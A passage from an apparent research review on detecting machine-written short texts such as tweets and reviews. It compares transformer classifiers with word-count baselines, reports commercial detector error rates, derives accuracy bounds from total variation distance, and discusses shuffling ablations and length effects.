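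The gain also depends on which posts are in the test. The probe scored higher than the surface features on all four versions combined, but half of the machine posts in that test contained the added emotional phrase, which often came with a long dash. The probe scored lower than the surface features on the original and factual posts alone. A probe trained only on those two versions reached 0.804, slightly above the surface features. Zhou and Zhan give no surface-feature score for the cleaned posts, so the gain without the markers is unknown.

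Replies on X give a mixed result even without a transformer-friendly or baseline-friendly marker to blame. Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, used 1,000 human replies each in English and German. For every one, they generated a reply with Qwen3-8B and another with a version of that model trained further on real replies. The classifier had to tell all three kinds apart, so guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.33. Boosted decision trees did the classification from either TF-IDF counts of single words or frozen vectors from an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

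| Input | German, macro-F1 | English, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF word counts | 0.690 | 0.600 |
| Frozen Qwen3 vectors | 0.637 | 0.655 |
| Word counts, fastText word vectors and style features | 0.730 | 0.697 |

The transformer's vectors trailed by 5.3 points in German and led by 5.5 in English. With so few texts, chance could account for much of these differences. If a fifth of the 3,000 texts in each language were used for testing, each score would have a margin of error of roughly four points. Adding other simple features to the word counts gave the best results. Münker and colleagues did not fine-tune a transformer as a detector. Decision trees also may not be the best way to use its vectors, since the linear probes described earlier did well with a plain weighted sum.

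The simple classifier, which used word counts, also did worse when the generator had been further trained on real replies. In German, its F1 was 0.833 on replies from the unmodified model and 0.596 on those from the further-trained model. In English, the figures were 0.780 and 0.500. Even a single short reply from an unmodified chatbot has a recognisable vocabulary, and training on real replies removes much of it.

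### Error rates of ready-made detectors by length

Someone who wants to check reviews or comments is more likely to use an existing detector than to train one. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI) and the open RoBERTa detector that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 output. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and passages of similar length from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

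Each cell below gives the share of human passages wrongly flagged, then the share of machine passages missed, averaged over the four generators:

| Passages | Average words (human) | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 967 | 0% / 0% | 0.3% / 0.2% | 0.5% / 1.0% | 53.2% / 12.0% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 69.1% / 3.8% |
| News | 460 | 0.1% / 0.2% | 0.3% / 0.4% | 1.0% / 0.8% | 77.8% / 10.3% |
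| Blogs | 199 | 0% / 0.4% | 0% / 0.7% | 0.5% / 2.4% | 64.9% / 14.9% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% / 0.8% | 2.2% / 3.3% | 1.0% / 4.0% | 51.8% / 23.8% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% / 0.4% | 1.7% / 1.0% | 2.4% / 3.3% | 30.6% / 33.6% |
| All passages under 50 words | under 50 | 1.2% / 1.7% | not tested | 2.4% / 9.5% | 38.0% / 24.2% |

The last row pools the published rates for four genres, weighted by passage counts inferred from those rates. Jabarian and Imas left out OriginalityAI because it rejected some of these passages as too short.

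The commercial detectors made more errors on short passages, but Pangram stayed below 2% on both measures. Short passages written by current models can therefore be detected, at least when the model was simply asked to write on a given topic. The genres differ in style as well as length, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Miss rates for single genres under 50 words can be unreliable because some of the samples are small. The miss rates for news are all multiples of one ninth, which implies only nine machine passages from each generator. Pangram's 22.2% miss rate on news by Claude Opus 4 would therefore be two missed passages. The other genres had about 67 Amazon reviews, 58 blog posts and 30 restaurant reviews.

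Jabarian and Imas also chose each detector's threshold using the same passages on which they measured its errors. This makes every detector look somewhat better than it would with a threshold fixed in advance, especially in the smallest groups.

A later test by the research organisation Epoch AI judged the same commercial products by their default verdicts, which avoids this problem. According to the news site The Decoder, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages and OriginalityAI flagged 19, or 3.8%. No detector missed more than 0.7% of the machine texts written from simple prompts, though all three missed more when the generator imitated a particular author. Even if a detector makes no errors on n independent texts, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, or 0.6% for 495 passages.

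RoBERTa's figures are suspect. At the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 95% of the human passages in Jabarian and Imas's test. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), OpenAI's RoBERTa detector flagged only 1.7% of 59,947 Reddit posts at the same threshold. Differences between the texts are unlikely to explain so large a gap. One of the two research teams may have swapped the detector's "human" and "machine" outputs. If Jabarian and Imas did so, the detector's AUCs on passages under 50 words would fall from 0.57–0.79 to 0.21–0.43. It would still be a poor detector of current models, but the error rates in the table would be wrong.

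Taken at face value, the differences between these detectors are larger than many gains over simple baselines. Balanced accuracy on passages under 50 words was 98.6% for Pangram, 94.1% for GPTZero and 68.9% for RoBERTa. The gap of about 30 points between Pangram and RoBERTa is more than three times RoBERTa's gain over word counts on the 2020 tweets. The RoBERTa detector in the short-passage comparison was trained on GPT-2 output in 2019, so there is no particular reason to expect it to recognise text from Claude Opus 4.

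Trokhymovych and colleagues provide a cleaner test of how much the training texts matter, because they compared two detectors built on the same pretrained model, XLM-RoBERTa. On their messages, the detector trained on messages of the same kind had an AUC of 0.969, and the one trained on MultiSocial, another social media collection, had an AUC of 0.700. The simple style classifier, trained on the same kind of messages as the first detector, scored 0.858. Changing the training texts changed the transformer's AUC by 0.269, while replacing the style classifier with a transformer trained on the same texts gained 0.111.

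An accuracy gain therefore shows the effect of the classifier type only if both classifiers were trained on the same texts. Jabarian and Imas tested no word-count classifier, so their results show how well ready-made detectors work on short passages but not how much of that performance requires a transformer. A word-count classifier could be trained on current short reviews and tested on the same passages as Pangram. The difference in accuracy would be an upper limit on what the transformer contributes, since Pangram's larger training collection would also help it.

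## Finding out where the gain comes from

A transformer classifier may beat a word-count classifier because it uses word order, because pretraining taught it about English, or because it makes better use of the same word counts. Comparing the two classifiers' accuracy isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Probability theory explains why and suggests experiments that can distinguish between them.

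### What accuracy can prove

Suppose that half the test texts are human and half machine-written, and that a detector somehow knows how often each source produces every possible text. Its best rule is to name, for each text, the source that produces that text more often. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, adds up the errors this rule still makes and shows that they depend on a single number, the total variation distance (TV):

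TV = ½ × Σ |P_H(x) − P_M(x)|

P_H(x) is the probability that a human text is x, P_M(x) is the same for a machine text, and the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if people and the machine produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text can come from both. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) gives an equivalent definition: TV is the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any set of texts. One such set is the texts that a detector flags, so its true-positive rate can't exceed its false-positive rate by more than TV. With equal classes, this means

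best accuracy = ½ + TV / 2

A classifier that uses only word counts has less information than one that uses the full text. *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models* (Helm, Priebe and Yang, 2023) applies to detection the general rule that converting texts into another form before classifying them can't lower the smallest possible error. The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine word counts therefore can't exceed the TV between the full texts. The rule doesn't determine how large the difference between the two values is.

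In the simplest example, every text has two words, A and B:

| Text | Human texts | Machine texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B | 50% | 80% | 0.3 |
| B A | 50% | 20% | 0.3 |

The total variation distance (TV) is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so the best possible accuracy is 65%. A classifier that uses word order reaches this by flagging every "A B", which catches 80% of the machine texts and correctly labels 50% of the human ones. A classifier that uses only word counts scores 50%, because the counts are the same in every text and their TV is 0. The 15-point gain therefore comes entirely from word order.

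A transformer can also outperform a simple classifier without using word order. In the earlier example of British and American spelling, word counts alone are enough to identify the source perfectly, but a classifier that adds up word weights can't detect whether two spellings match. If the four combinations of spellings are equally common, it gets at most three of them right, or 75%, while a transformer can reach 100%.

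With real texts, nobody knows P_H and P_M, and a measured accuracy gives only a lower limit, apart from sampling error:

TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

Suppose a word-count classifier scores 60% and a transformer 81%. The TV is then at least 0.20 between word counts and at least 0.62 between full texts. But the TV between word counts could also be 0.62 or more, since a better classifier might score higher using the same counts. So even with a 21-point gap, word order could carry a great deal of information or none.

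Word order adds information only if people and the language model arrange the same words differently. The probability of a text is the probability of its word counts times the probability of its word order given those counts. If the probability of the order given the counts is the same for both sources, the total variation distance (TV) between them is the same for word counts as for full texts. In a short text, grammar may leave few natural arrangements. The words in "the food was not good" can be ordered in 120 ways, but a person or a language model would write hardly any of them.

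These values are also specific to one pair of sources. As Schnell points out, there is no single distribution of human writing, and a generator's output changes with its version, prompt and sampling settings.

### BERT and word counts on GPT-2 text

The comparison by Ippolito and colleagues is unusually well controlled. They generated text with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For each decoding strategy, they paired 250,000 generated passages with 250,000 passages of web text from the same source as GPT-2's training data, so that a classifier could not tell them apart by genre. They then dropped passages shorter than 192 tokens, which left about 200,000 to 220,000 of each kind for training and about 4,000 of each for testing.

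The choice of human text greatly affects how well a detector scores. GLTR, a simple detector that counts how often a text uses a language model's most likely next words, had earlier reached an AUC of 0.87 when the human texts were children's books, scientific abstracts and newspaper articles. Ippolito and colleagues used the same method on the matched web text and got AUCs between 0.52 and 0.56.

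Their word-count classifier was logistic regression on the counts of the 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Their transformer was BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT, fine-tuned separately for each strategy. The table repeats the accuracies at 192 tokens and adds two figures for BERT. The first is the accuracy it could have reached with a better threshold, estimated from its AUC by assuming that the two classes' scores follow bell curves of equal width. The second is its average predicted probability that a text is machine-written, which should be close to 50%.

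| Decoding strategy | Word counts | BERT | BERT, best threshold (estimate) | BERT's average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 40) | 79% | 88% | 95% | 60.9% |
| Nucleus (p = 0.96) | 60% | 81% | 81% | 51.7% |
| Untruncated | 59% | 79% | 84% | 38.3% |

The gains of 9, 21 and 20 points are far too large to be due to chance, since with this many test texts the margin of error on each is under two points.

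As noted earlier, BERT's AUC of 0.99 on top-k text implies that a different threshold would have raised its accuracy above 88%. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use a limit on AUC that shows by how much, without assuming bell curves. If a detector's true-positive rate never exceeds its false-positive rate by more than D, then

AUC ≤ ½ + D − D²/2

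An AUC of 0.99 requires D to be at least 0.86, so with classes of equal size, some threshold must give an accuracy of at least (1 + 0.86) / 2, or 93%.

The average predictions also suggest that BERT's default threshold was in the wrong place. They are furthest from 50% for top-k and untruncated text, the two cases where the estimate is well above the measured accuracy. (Ippolito and colleagues' figures conflict on which class each classifier predicted more often, but they agree that each one predicted one class more than the other.) The word-count classifier did not have this problem, since the same estimate puts its best accuracies at 79%, 61% and 59%, almost exactly what it scored. With better thresholds, BERT's gains would be roughly 16, 20 and 25 points.

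The gain is smallest on top-k text because top-k sampling makes common words even more frequent. Ippolito and colleagues report that the 500 most common tokens account for up to 80% of the probability in top-k text, while human text and the other strategies need at least 1,100 tokens to reach that share. A word-count classifier can detect this difference and reaches 79% accuracy, so any other classifier can gain at most 21 points. Under nucleus and untruncated sampling, word frequencies stay close to those in human text, so the word-count classifier has little difference to detect.

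Ippolito and colleagues conclude from BERT's lead that detection can't be fully solved without "complex sequence-based understanding". Their data suggest that context helps. On nucleus and untruncated text, a threshold on the passage's total probability under GPT-2 scored 63% and 65%, better than logistic regression on 50,000 word counts. GPT-2 computes each token's probability from the tokens before it. But BERT also had pretraining and could combine words in ways that logistic regression can't, so its lead doesn't measure the value of sequence alone. Ippolito and colleagues themselves cite doubts about whether BERT understands meaning or exploits accidental statistical differences.

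Word-count classifiers can also score higher than they did here. OpenAI's 2019 baseline did much better on text from the same size of GPT-2, though its longer documents probably explain much of the difference.

### One word of priming

Ippolito and colleagues also found that a transformer can score well by using a cue that requires no understanding. They generated every dataset twice, once without a prompt and once from a single token of human web text. In the second version, called primed text, each human passage in the training data had a machine passage beginning with the same token.

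BERT's accuracy on top-k texts cut to two tokens was about 90% without priming and about 65% with it. Without priming, the first token of a top-k text is always one of the same 40. A detector that flagged every text starting with one of those 40 would catch all the machine texts, and would be 90% accurate if a fifth of human texts also started with one. Priming replaces the first token with a human one, so the generator produces only the second.

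The effect shrinks as texts get longer, but at 192 tokens, accuracy on top-k text was still six points lower with priming. Priming mattered less for the other strategies, because nucleus sampling could start a text with any of 3,075 tokens and untruncated sampling with any of 50,000.

The comparison with word counts used primed text, so this cue didn't inflate BERT's gain there. A short-text dataset can easily contain a similar cue, since chatbots often open their answers in the same few ways. BERT can use the position of the first word, which word counts don't record. Adding the first word to the baseline as a separate feature is an easy way to find out how much of a gain depends on it.

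### A study in which word order hardly mattered

Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*. They tested whether a classifier could tell which settings a generator had used. Starting from about 90,000 news articles, they had Grover, a language model for news, write the same number of new articles under each setting. In ten tasks, classifiers then had to identify the setting from three or five options, such as k = 10, 20 or 30.

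All the classifiers learned from the labelled articles alone. The simplest averaged the vectors of the words in an article and applied a linear layer, which makes it a word-count classifier. The transformer had four layers and represented each word with 64 numbers. Tay and colleagues then repeated the tasks with the human articles as an extra class. These are the average accuracies:

| What the settings varied | Word counts | Transformer | Word counts, human text added | Transformer, human text added |
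|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus p, 0.75 to 0.95 | 60.1% | 61.2% | 69.3% | 72.1% |
| Top-k k, 10 to 50 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 69.9% | 70.3% |
| Length of the human opening | 33.0% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 44.9% |
| Model size | 43.7% | 42.2% | 58.6% | 59.6% |
| All ten tasks | 47.86% | 48.74% | 60.27% | 62.16% |
| Guessing | 29.33% | 29.33% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

(Tay and colleagues give 24.17% for guessing with human text added, but they count one task with six classes as if it had three.)

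The transformer gained an average of 0.9 points without human text and 1.9 with it. Tay and colleagues infer that the traces lie mostly in word choice and that word order "does not matter too much".

The paper's own results show that these accuracies are well below what word counts allow. When the task was to tell whether k was 10, 20 or 30, the word-count classifier scored 54.5%. With human articles added, it scored 73.3% on four equally common classes. Even if it recognised every human article, it must have named the right k for at least 64.4% of the machine articles. That second classifier could be used on the original task by ignoring its "human" answer, so 54.5% can't have been the limit, unless the two experiments used different articles. The transformer's accuracy on machine articles also rose, from 55.2% to at least 66.1%. Because both classifiers originally scored about ten points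 or more below what they could have reached, the 0.7-point difference between them is weak evidence about what the texts contain.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies cover different tasks. Raising k from 10 to 30 mainly lets less common words into the text, and word counts measure that change directly. Human and machine writing may differ in other ways. Tay and colleagues report that a classifier recognised human articles with over 90% accuracy, but they don't give that figure for each classifier. So we don't know how much their transformer gained in telling human from machine text.

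The transformers also differ greatly. BERT-Large has 24 layers, represents each token with 1,024 numbers and was pretrained extensively, while Tay and colleagues' model was tiny and had no pretraining. Word order may add only a point or two, with pretraining accounting for most of BERT's lead. Or word order may matter a good deal, but a small network may be unable to learn to use it from the labelled articles alone. Both explanations fit both studies. We can't tell from these studies which is right, because neither tested the same transformer on the same texts with the words in order and out of order.

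More recent results suggest that sampling settings are now harder to detect. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a large pretrained transformer to tell apart Llama 3.1 answers written with different decoding strategies. For pairs of strategies, accuracy was between 50.0% and 59.6%, against 50% for guessing. For five temperatures from 0 to 1, it was 37.9%, against 20%. This classifier was stronger than Tay and colleagues' but did worse on a similar task, probably because the text came from a chatbot rather than a plain news model.

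### Experiments that separate the causes

Each of these comparisons changes one thing and keeps the texts the same:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Transformer on original texts and on texts with shuffled words | The value of word order to that transformer |
| Transformer on shuffled texts and word-count classifier | How much better the transformer uses the word counts |
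| Pretrained transformer and the same design trained from scratch | The value of pretraining |
| Frozen transformer with a linear classifier and the fully fine-tuned model | The value of changing the network itself |
| Both classifiers at several equal training sizes | How far the gain depends on the amount of data |

Shuffling the words in each text is the most direct test of whether the gain comes from word order. After random shuffling, only the word counts can reveal a text's source, so the TV between shuffled human and model texts equals the TV between their word counts. If a transformer trained on shuffled texts still beats the word-count classifier, the difference must come from the classifiers.

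The transformer should be retrained on shuffled texts. A transformer trained on normal texts also loses accuracy when tested on shuffled ones, but partly because the input is unfamiliar.

Sun and colleagues ran this experiment on a related problem, identifying which language model wrote an answer. One test covered five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, and another covered four smaller open models. They used 10,000 answers from each model for training and 1,000 for testing. The transformer was LLM2vec, which adapts a large language model to represent texts as vectors, and the simple classifier was logistic regression on TF-IDF values of words and word pairs.

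| Classifier and input | Five chatbots | Four open models |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original answers | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Transformer, punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| Transformer, words also shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| TF-IDF, logistic regression | 85.5% | 83.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% |

Of the transformer's total gain of 11.6 points on the five chatbots, 2.0 come from punctuation and formatting, 6.2 from word order, and 3.4 from better use of the words. For the open models, the shares are 2.5, 4.9 and 5.2 points respectively. The last share means that the transformer was more accurate on shuffled words than logistic regression was on words in order, even though logistic regression also had word pairs, so a baseline's score is only a lower limit.

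Shuffling more than doubled the error rate for the five chatbots, from 4.9% to 11.1%. Sun and colleagues call the effect "minimal" because accuracy was still 88.9%, far above guessing.

The share of the gain attributed to word order is approximate. Shuffled text is unlike anything in LLM2vec's pretraining data, which may exaggerate the drop in accuracy. On the other hand, the cleaning that Sun and colleagues describe doesn't remove capital letters, so some information about position may survive shuffling. For example, "Certainly" with a capital C still looks like the start of an answer.

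In *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues found a similar leak in language models trained on shuffled sentences. The models retained some information about word order, partly because of how earlier researchers had shuffled the sentences. For instance, shuffling whole words leaves the tokens within each word in their original order.

### The choice of transformer and the amount of training data

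The size of a gain also depends on which transformer a researcher picks. On the same answers from the five chatbots, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained networks:

| Network | Accuracy | Lead over TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 90.5% | 5.0 points |
| ELMo | 90.8% | 5.3 points |
| BERT | 91.1% | 5.6 points |
| GPT-2 | 92.1% | 6.6 points |
| LLM2vec | 97.1% | 11.6 points |

LLM2vec's lead is about twice BERT's on the same texts. ELMo, which is pretrained but is a recurrent network rather than a transformer, scored within 0.3 points of BERT. Pretraining therefore seems to matter more than the transformer design, at least on this task.

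Training data can even reverse a comparison. *RepreGuard* gives the AUC of a fine-tuned RoBERTa on ChatGPT texts for different numbers of training texts. *RepreGuard* also includes Fast-DetectGPT, which uses labelled texts only to set its threshold:

| Training texts | RoBERTa | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.606 | 0.848 |
| 128 | 0.681 | 0.847 |
| 256 | 0.843 | 0.848 |
| 1,024 | 0.886 | 0.847 |

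RoBERTa trails by 0.166 with 128 texts and leads by 0.039 with 1,024. A single training size would have supported either conclusion.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) keeps the data equal by running a word-frequency detector and a RoBERTa-based detector on the same 3,955 papers, with the same ten random splits and scoring rules. The word-frequency detector estimates how likely each word is to occur in a sentence of a human abstract and in a sentence of an AI rewrite. The ten splits also show how much each result varies with the choice of training papers.

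### Tests on human-or-machine detectors

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have applied parts of this approach to detectors. The simplest example is in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), which describes informal trials with the commercial detector Pangram. Rearranging the paragraphs of one machine-written text, without changing a sentence, lowered its score from 89% AI to 79% or 65%, depending on the arrangement. A classifier based only on word counts would have given the same score each time, so Pangram must use more than word counts. The trial doesn't show that this additional information makes Pangram more accurate.

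*When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) shuffled the tokens of each text until it was meaningless, then selected texts that differed strongly along one direction in a language model's internal vectors. Detectors could still separate those texts, so they evidently respond to some property that survives shuffling. Because the experiment selected texts for that property, it can't show how much of the detectors' usual accuracy depends on it.

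*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) shuffled the words within each sentence to measure how much word order contributes to making a text compressible, meaning that software can store it in less space because it contains repeated patterns. GPT texts had a fairly varied vocabulary but still compressed better than human ones, so the study attributes their regularity to structure rather than repeated words. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) uses a related idea for detection. It measures how well a language model predicts a text before and after shuffling, and classifies the text based on those values. It normally shuffles whole sentences, but it shuffles the words if the text has only one sentence, as many tweets do.

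The reverse experiment removes the words and keeps the grammar. *DependencyAI* (2026) replaces each word with its grammatical role, such as subject or object, and trains a classifier on the sequences of roles. If such a classifier beats guessing, human and machine texts differ in grammar as well as vocabulary. Counts of single roles still partly reflect word counts, because a text with many articles has many uses of "the" and "a". Comparing a classifier that counts single roles with one that also counts sequences of them would isolate the effect of order.

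None of these results divides a transformer's gain on short human and machine texts the way Sun and colleagues' experiment allows for chatbots. That would take little extra work on an existing dataset:

1. Lowercase all texts and remove punctuation, so that capitals and full stops don't reveal the original order. Keep the uncleaned texts for a separate comparison.
2. Train the word-count classifier and the pretrained transformer on the same cleaned texts.
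3. Shuffle the words of every text and train the transformer again, with several random seeds and a new shuffle for each.
4. Repeat both versions with a transformer of the same design trained from scratch. It has never seen normal English, so shuffled text is no stranger to it than ordinary text.

A further refinement shows how much order is needed. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), which studies the written reasoning of language models and not detection, cuts texts into blocks of n words and shuffles the blocks, leaving the order inside each block intact. It then calculates how much of the lost accuracy comes back. Adapted to short texts, the measure is

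recovery(n) = (accuracy with n-word blocks − accuracy with shuffled words) / (accuracy in original order − accuracy with shuffled words)

Suppose that on cleaned tweets a word-count classifier scores 74%, and a transformer scores 78% when the words are shuffled, 82% when three-word blocks are shuffled and 84% in the original order. Better use of the words then accounts for four points of the ten-point gain, and word order for the other six. Keeping three-word blocks intact recovers four of those six points, so a word-count classifier that also counted two- and three-word sequences might close much of the gap.

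## Measuring how accuracy changes with text length

Detectors usually do better on longer texts, but two classifiers may not improve at the same rate. A transformer that is 20 percentage points more accurate than a word-count classifier on 200-word passages could have a larger or smaller lead on tweets. Researchers have to test both classifiers at several lengths to find out.

### Why length helps

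In the earlier two-word example, where people write "A B" half the time and the machine 80% of the time, the best possible accuracy was 65%. Now suppose that a text contains several pairs and that the writer chooses the order of each one independently. The best classifier counts the pairs that read "A B" and flags the text if there are enough of them:

| Pairs in the text | Average "A B" count, human | Average "A B" count, machine | Flag the text at | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Accuracy |
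|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 65% |
| 9 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 6 | 91.4% | 25.4% | 83% |
| 25 | 12.5 | 20 | 17 | 95.3% | 5.4% | 95% |

Accuracy rises because the two averages move apart faster than the counts spread out. With n pairs, the averages differ by 0.3n, while the standard deviation of the human count is only 0.5√n. The gap is 0.6√n standard deviations, which is 0.6 for one pair, 1.8 for nine and 3 for 25. The gains diminish as n grows, with 30 points of accuracy added between one pair and 25 but only about five between 25 and 100.

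*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to detectors that average a score over all the tokens in a text. If the averages follow bell curves, its formulas give a minimum length of

n = (z₁σ_H + z₂σ_M)² / (ρ(μ_M − μ_H)²)

Here μ_H and μ_M are the means of the token scores in human and machine text, and σ_H and σ_M are the standard deviations of those scores. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the acceptable false-positive and miss rates, and each is 1.64 for a rate of 5%. The factor ρ allows for dependence between tokens and equals 1 if they are independent.

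If both standard deviations are 1 and the means differ by 0.4, keeping both error rates at 5% takes 68 independent tokens. If the means differ by 0.2, it takes 271. Halving the difference quadruples the number of tokens needed, and changing the threshold cannot reduce that number.

### Why real tokens add less

Real tokens depend on one another. The evidence in a whole text is a sum with one term per token:

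ln(P_M(text) / P_H(text)) = Σ ln(P_M(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) / P_H(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A positive total is evidence that a machine wrote the text. After "the United States of", people and generators both nearly always write "America", so that token adds close to zero to the total. Writers also repeat their choices. If every writer in the two-word example picked one order and kept to it, 25 pairs would provide no more evidence than one, and the best accuracy would stay at 65%.

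In the minimum-length formula, a ρ below 1 represents this loss. At ρ = 0.25, 100 tokens provide as much evidence as 25 independent ones, and the minimum rises from 68 tokens to 271.

Dependence between words can also add evidence. In the earlier spelling example, only people mix British and American spellings, so "colour" alone doesn't indicate whether a person or a model wrote a text, but "colour" followed by "theater" shows that a person did. A classifier has to consider the two words together to use this evidence, so extra text that adds such pairs helps a transformer more than a classifier that adds up word weights.

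Some machine-written sentences, such as "Thank you for your letter", are ones a person might well write. In *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) found sentences that appeared word for word in both the human and the machine texts of all four datasets they checked, though generally not many. If a share α of a machine text's sentences look human, the main term in their estimate of the number of sentences needed for detection grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α)². If half the sentences look human, about four times as many would be needed.

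Extra text can't make the best possible classifier less accurate, since the classifier could ignore the added words. But Schnell points out that extra text may not make it more accurate either, and that its error rate isn't guaranteed to fall to zero.

### A result about the number of texts

Chakraborty and colleagues give a formula for how much evidence a detector needs to reach a chosen AUC:

n = Ω((1/δ²) × ln(1/(1 − AUC)))

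δ is the total variation distance between human and machine texts, and Ω means that n grows at least this fast, up to a constant factor. Halving δ quadruples n, while raising the target AUC from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles it.

The formula counts whole samples, such as posts from one account, not tokens. It assumes the samples are independent and all come from the same source. Adding a second post from the same account raises n, while making a post longer changes δ. The formula therefore supports judging an account by many posts, but it doesn't predict how quickly a single post becomes detectable as it gets longer. Chakraborty and colleagues also apply the formula to the sentences within a text, with extra terms that increase n when the sentences depend on one another.

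They present n as a requirement, but fewer samples are sometimes enough. If one machine post in ten contains a phrase that people never use, and machine and human posts are otherwise alike, δ is 0.1. The phrase then has a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 22 machine posts, which gives an AUC of 0.95. With its constant set to 1, the formula gives about 300 posts for the same AUC.

Their experiments support the idea that more text improves detection, but the measured gain is probably too large. The AUC of logistic regression on word counts rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two texts from the same source. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a second independent text should raise the AUC only to about 0.81. One possible explanation is that the same passages appeared in both training and test pairs.

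Chakraborty and colleagues also estimated the AUC of the best possible detector from how often word sequences occurred in each class. The estimate rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences of six. But they had only 500 passages per class in each dataset, and most six-word sequences would occur just once in so little text, so the estimate would approach 1 even for two sets of human texts.

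### Curves for older generators

Ippolito and colleagues cut their GPT-2 and human passages to ten lengths, from 2 to 192 tokens, and trained a separate BERT at each length. On unprimed text from nucleus or untruncated sampling, accuracy rose from 55% at 2 tokens to about 81% at 192. Working back from 81% with the square-root pattern in the two-word example gives 54% at 2 tokens, close to the measured 55%. Top-k text was much easier to detect. Accuracy was already above 80% at 16 tokens, partly because unprimed top-k text can begin with only 40 different tokens.

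OpenAI's RoBERTa detector needed about 100 tokens to pass 90% accuracy. Performance fell less as texts got shorter on ChatGPT's versions of arXiv articles. XLM-RoBERTa, trained and tested at each length, had an F1 of 98.9% on the first 1,000 characters and 94.6% on the first 125.

Studies disagree about how long a text must be before detection accuracy levels off. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) reports diminishing returns beyond 75 to 100 tokens for a score-based detector on Wikipedia passages. *MGTBench* (2023) found that detectors generally needed about 200 words to come close to their best F1 on essays. Its detectors were trained on full essays and tested on shortened ones, so some errors on short texts may come from the unfamiliar length rather than a lack of evidence.

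Later tests also found that detectors generally do worse on shorter texts. In *SOGPTSpotter* (2026), which covers answers on the programming site Stack Overflow, every detector's F1 improved as answers went from under 50 tokens to over 300. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* shortened essays of about 300 words to limits between 250 and 50 words, cutting only at the ends of sentences. All the detectors did worse on the shortened essays. RoBERTa declined least and was the best detector below 50 words, but still performed poorly there.

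### From 25 to 400 characters

Quaremba and colleagues provide a more detailed curve for very short texts. They trained RoBERTa and their two linear probes on arXiv texts from the DetectRL benchmark, with a separate model for each length. The AUCs include these:

| Characters | RoBERTa | Layer-by-layer probe | Joint probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.874 | 0.850 | 0.840 |
| 50 | 0.883 | 0.823 | 0.824 |
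| 75 | 0.904 | 0.881 | 0.903 |
| 100 | 0.969 | 0.908 | 0.960 |
| 125 | 0.926 | 0.966 | 0.982 |
| 150 | 0.936 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| 175 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.996 |
| 200 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| 400 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

RoBERTa led at 25 and 50 characters. From 125 characters, both probes matched it to within 0.01 or did better.

An AUC of 0.87 on 25 characters, or about four words, is surprisingly high. Academic abstracts often open with stock phrases, so their first few words may be unusually informative. In the earlier comparison, these detectors scored much higher on DetectRL texts than on social media posts, so real short posts may be harder to classify than the texts in this table.

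RoBERTa's AUC fell from 0.969 at 100 characters to 0.926 at 125, most likely because of randomness in its training. The longer excerpts presumably contain the shorter ones, so they should provide at least as much evidence. Chance variation in the test texts is an unlikely explanation because the drop exceeds the combined margins of error (roughly 0.016 and 0.024, with about 500 texts) and the probes improved over the same step.

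If one training run can shift the AUC by 0.04, RoBERTa's lead of 0.024 at 25 characters is weak evidence that it is the better detector. Its lead of about 0.06 at 50 characters is stronger evidence, but confirming it would take repeated runs. The probes' AUCs also dipped between 25 and 50 characters, so close comparisons of neighbouring points on any of these curves are unreliable.

### Training on short texts

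A detector trained on long texts can do badly on short ones, even when those contain enough evidence to classify them. In OpenAI's 2019 work, Solaiman and colleagues found that training RoBERTa on passages of random length, instead of one fixed length, made it considerably more accurate on short passages.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Chinese text in *EnsemJudge*. Their main classifiers were a Chinese RoBERTa and Qwen2.5, a language model with seven billion parameters. They trained a regular version of each and another on short excerpts. The test set included 1,000 texts at each of four lengths, on subjects and from generators that didn't appear in training. The shortest texts were 64 Chinese characters, roughly equivalent to 40 English words.

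They also tested a simple token-count method, which checks whether more of a text's tokens are typical of the human or the machine training texts. These are the macro-F1 scores:
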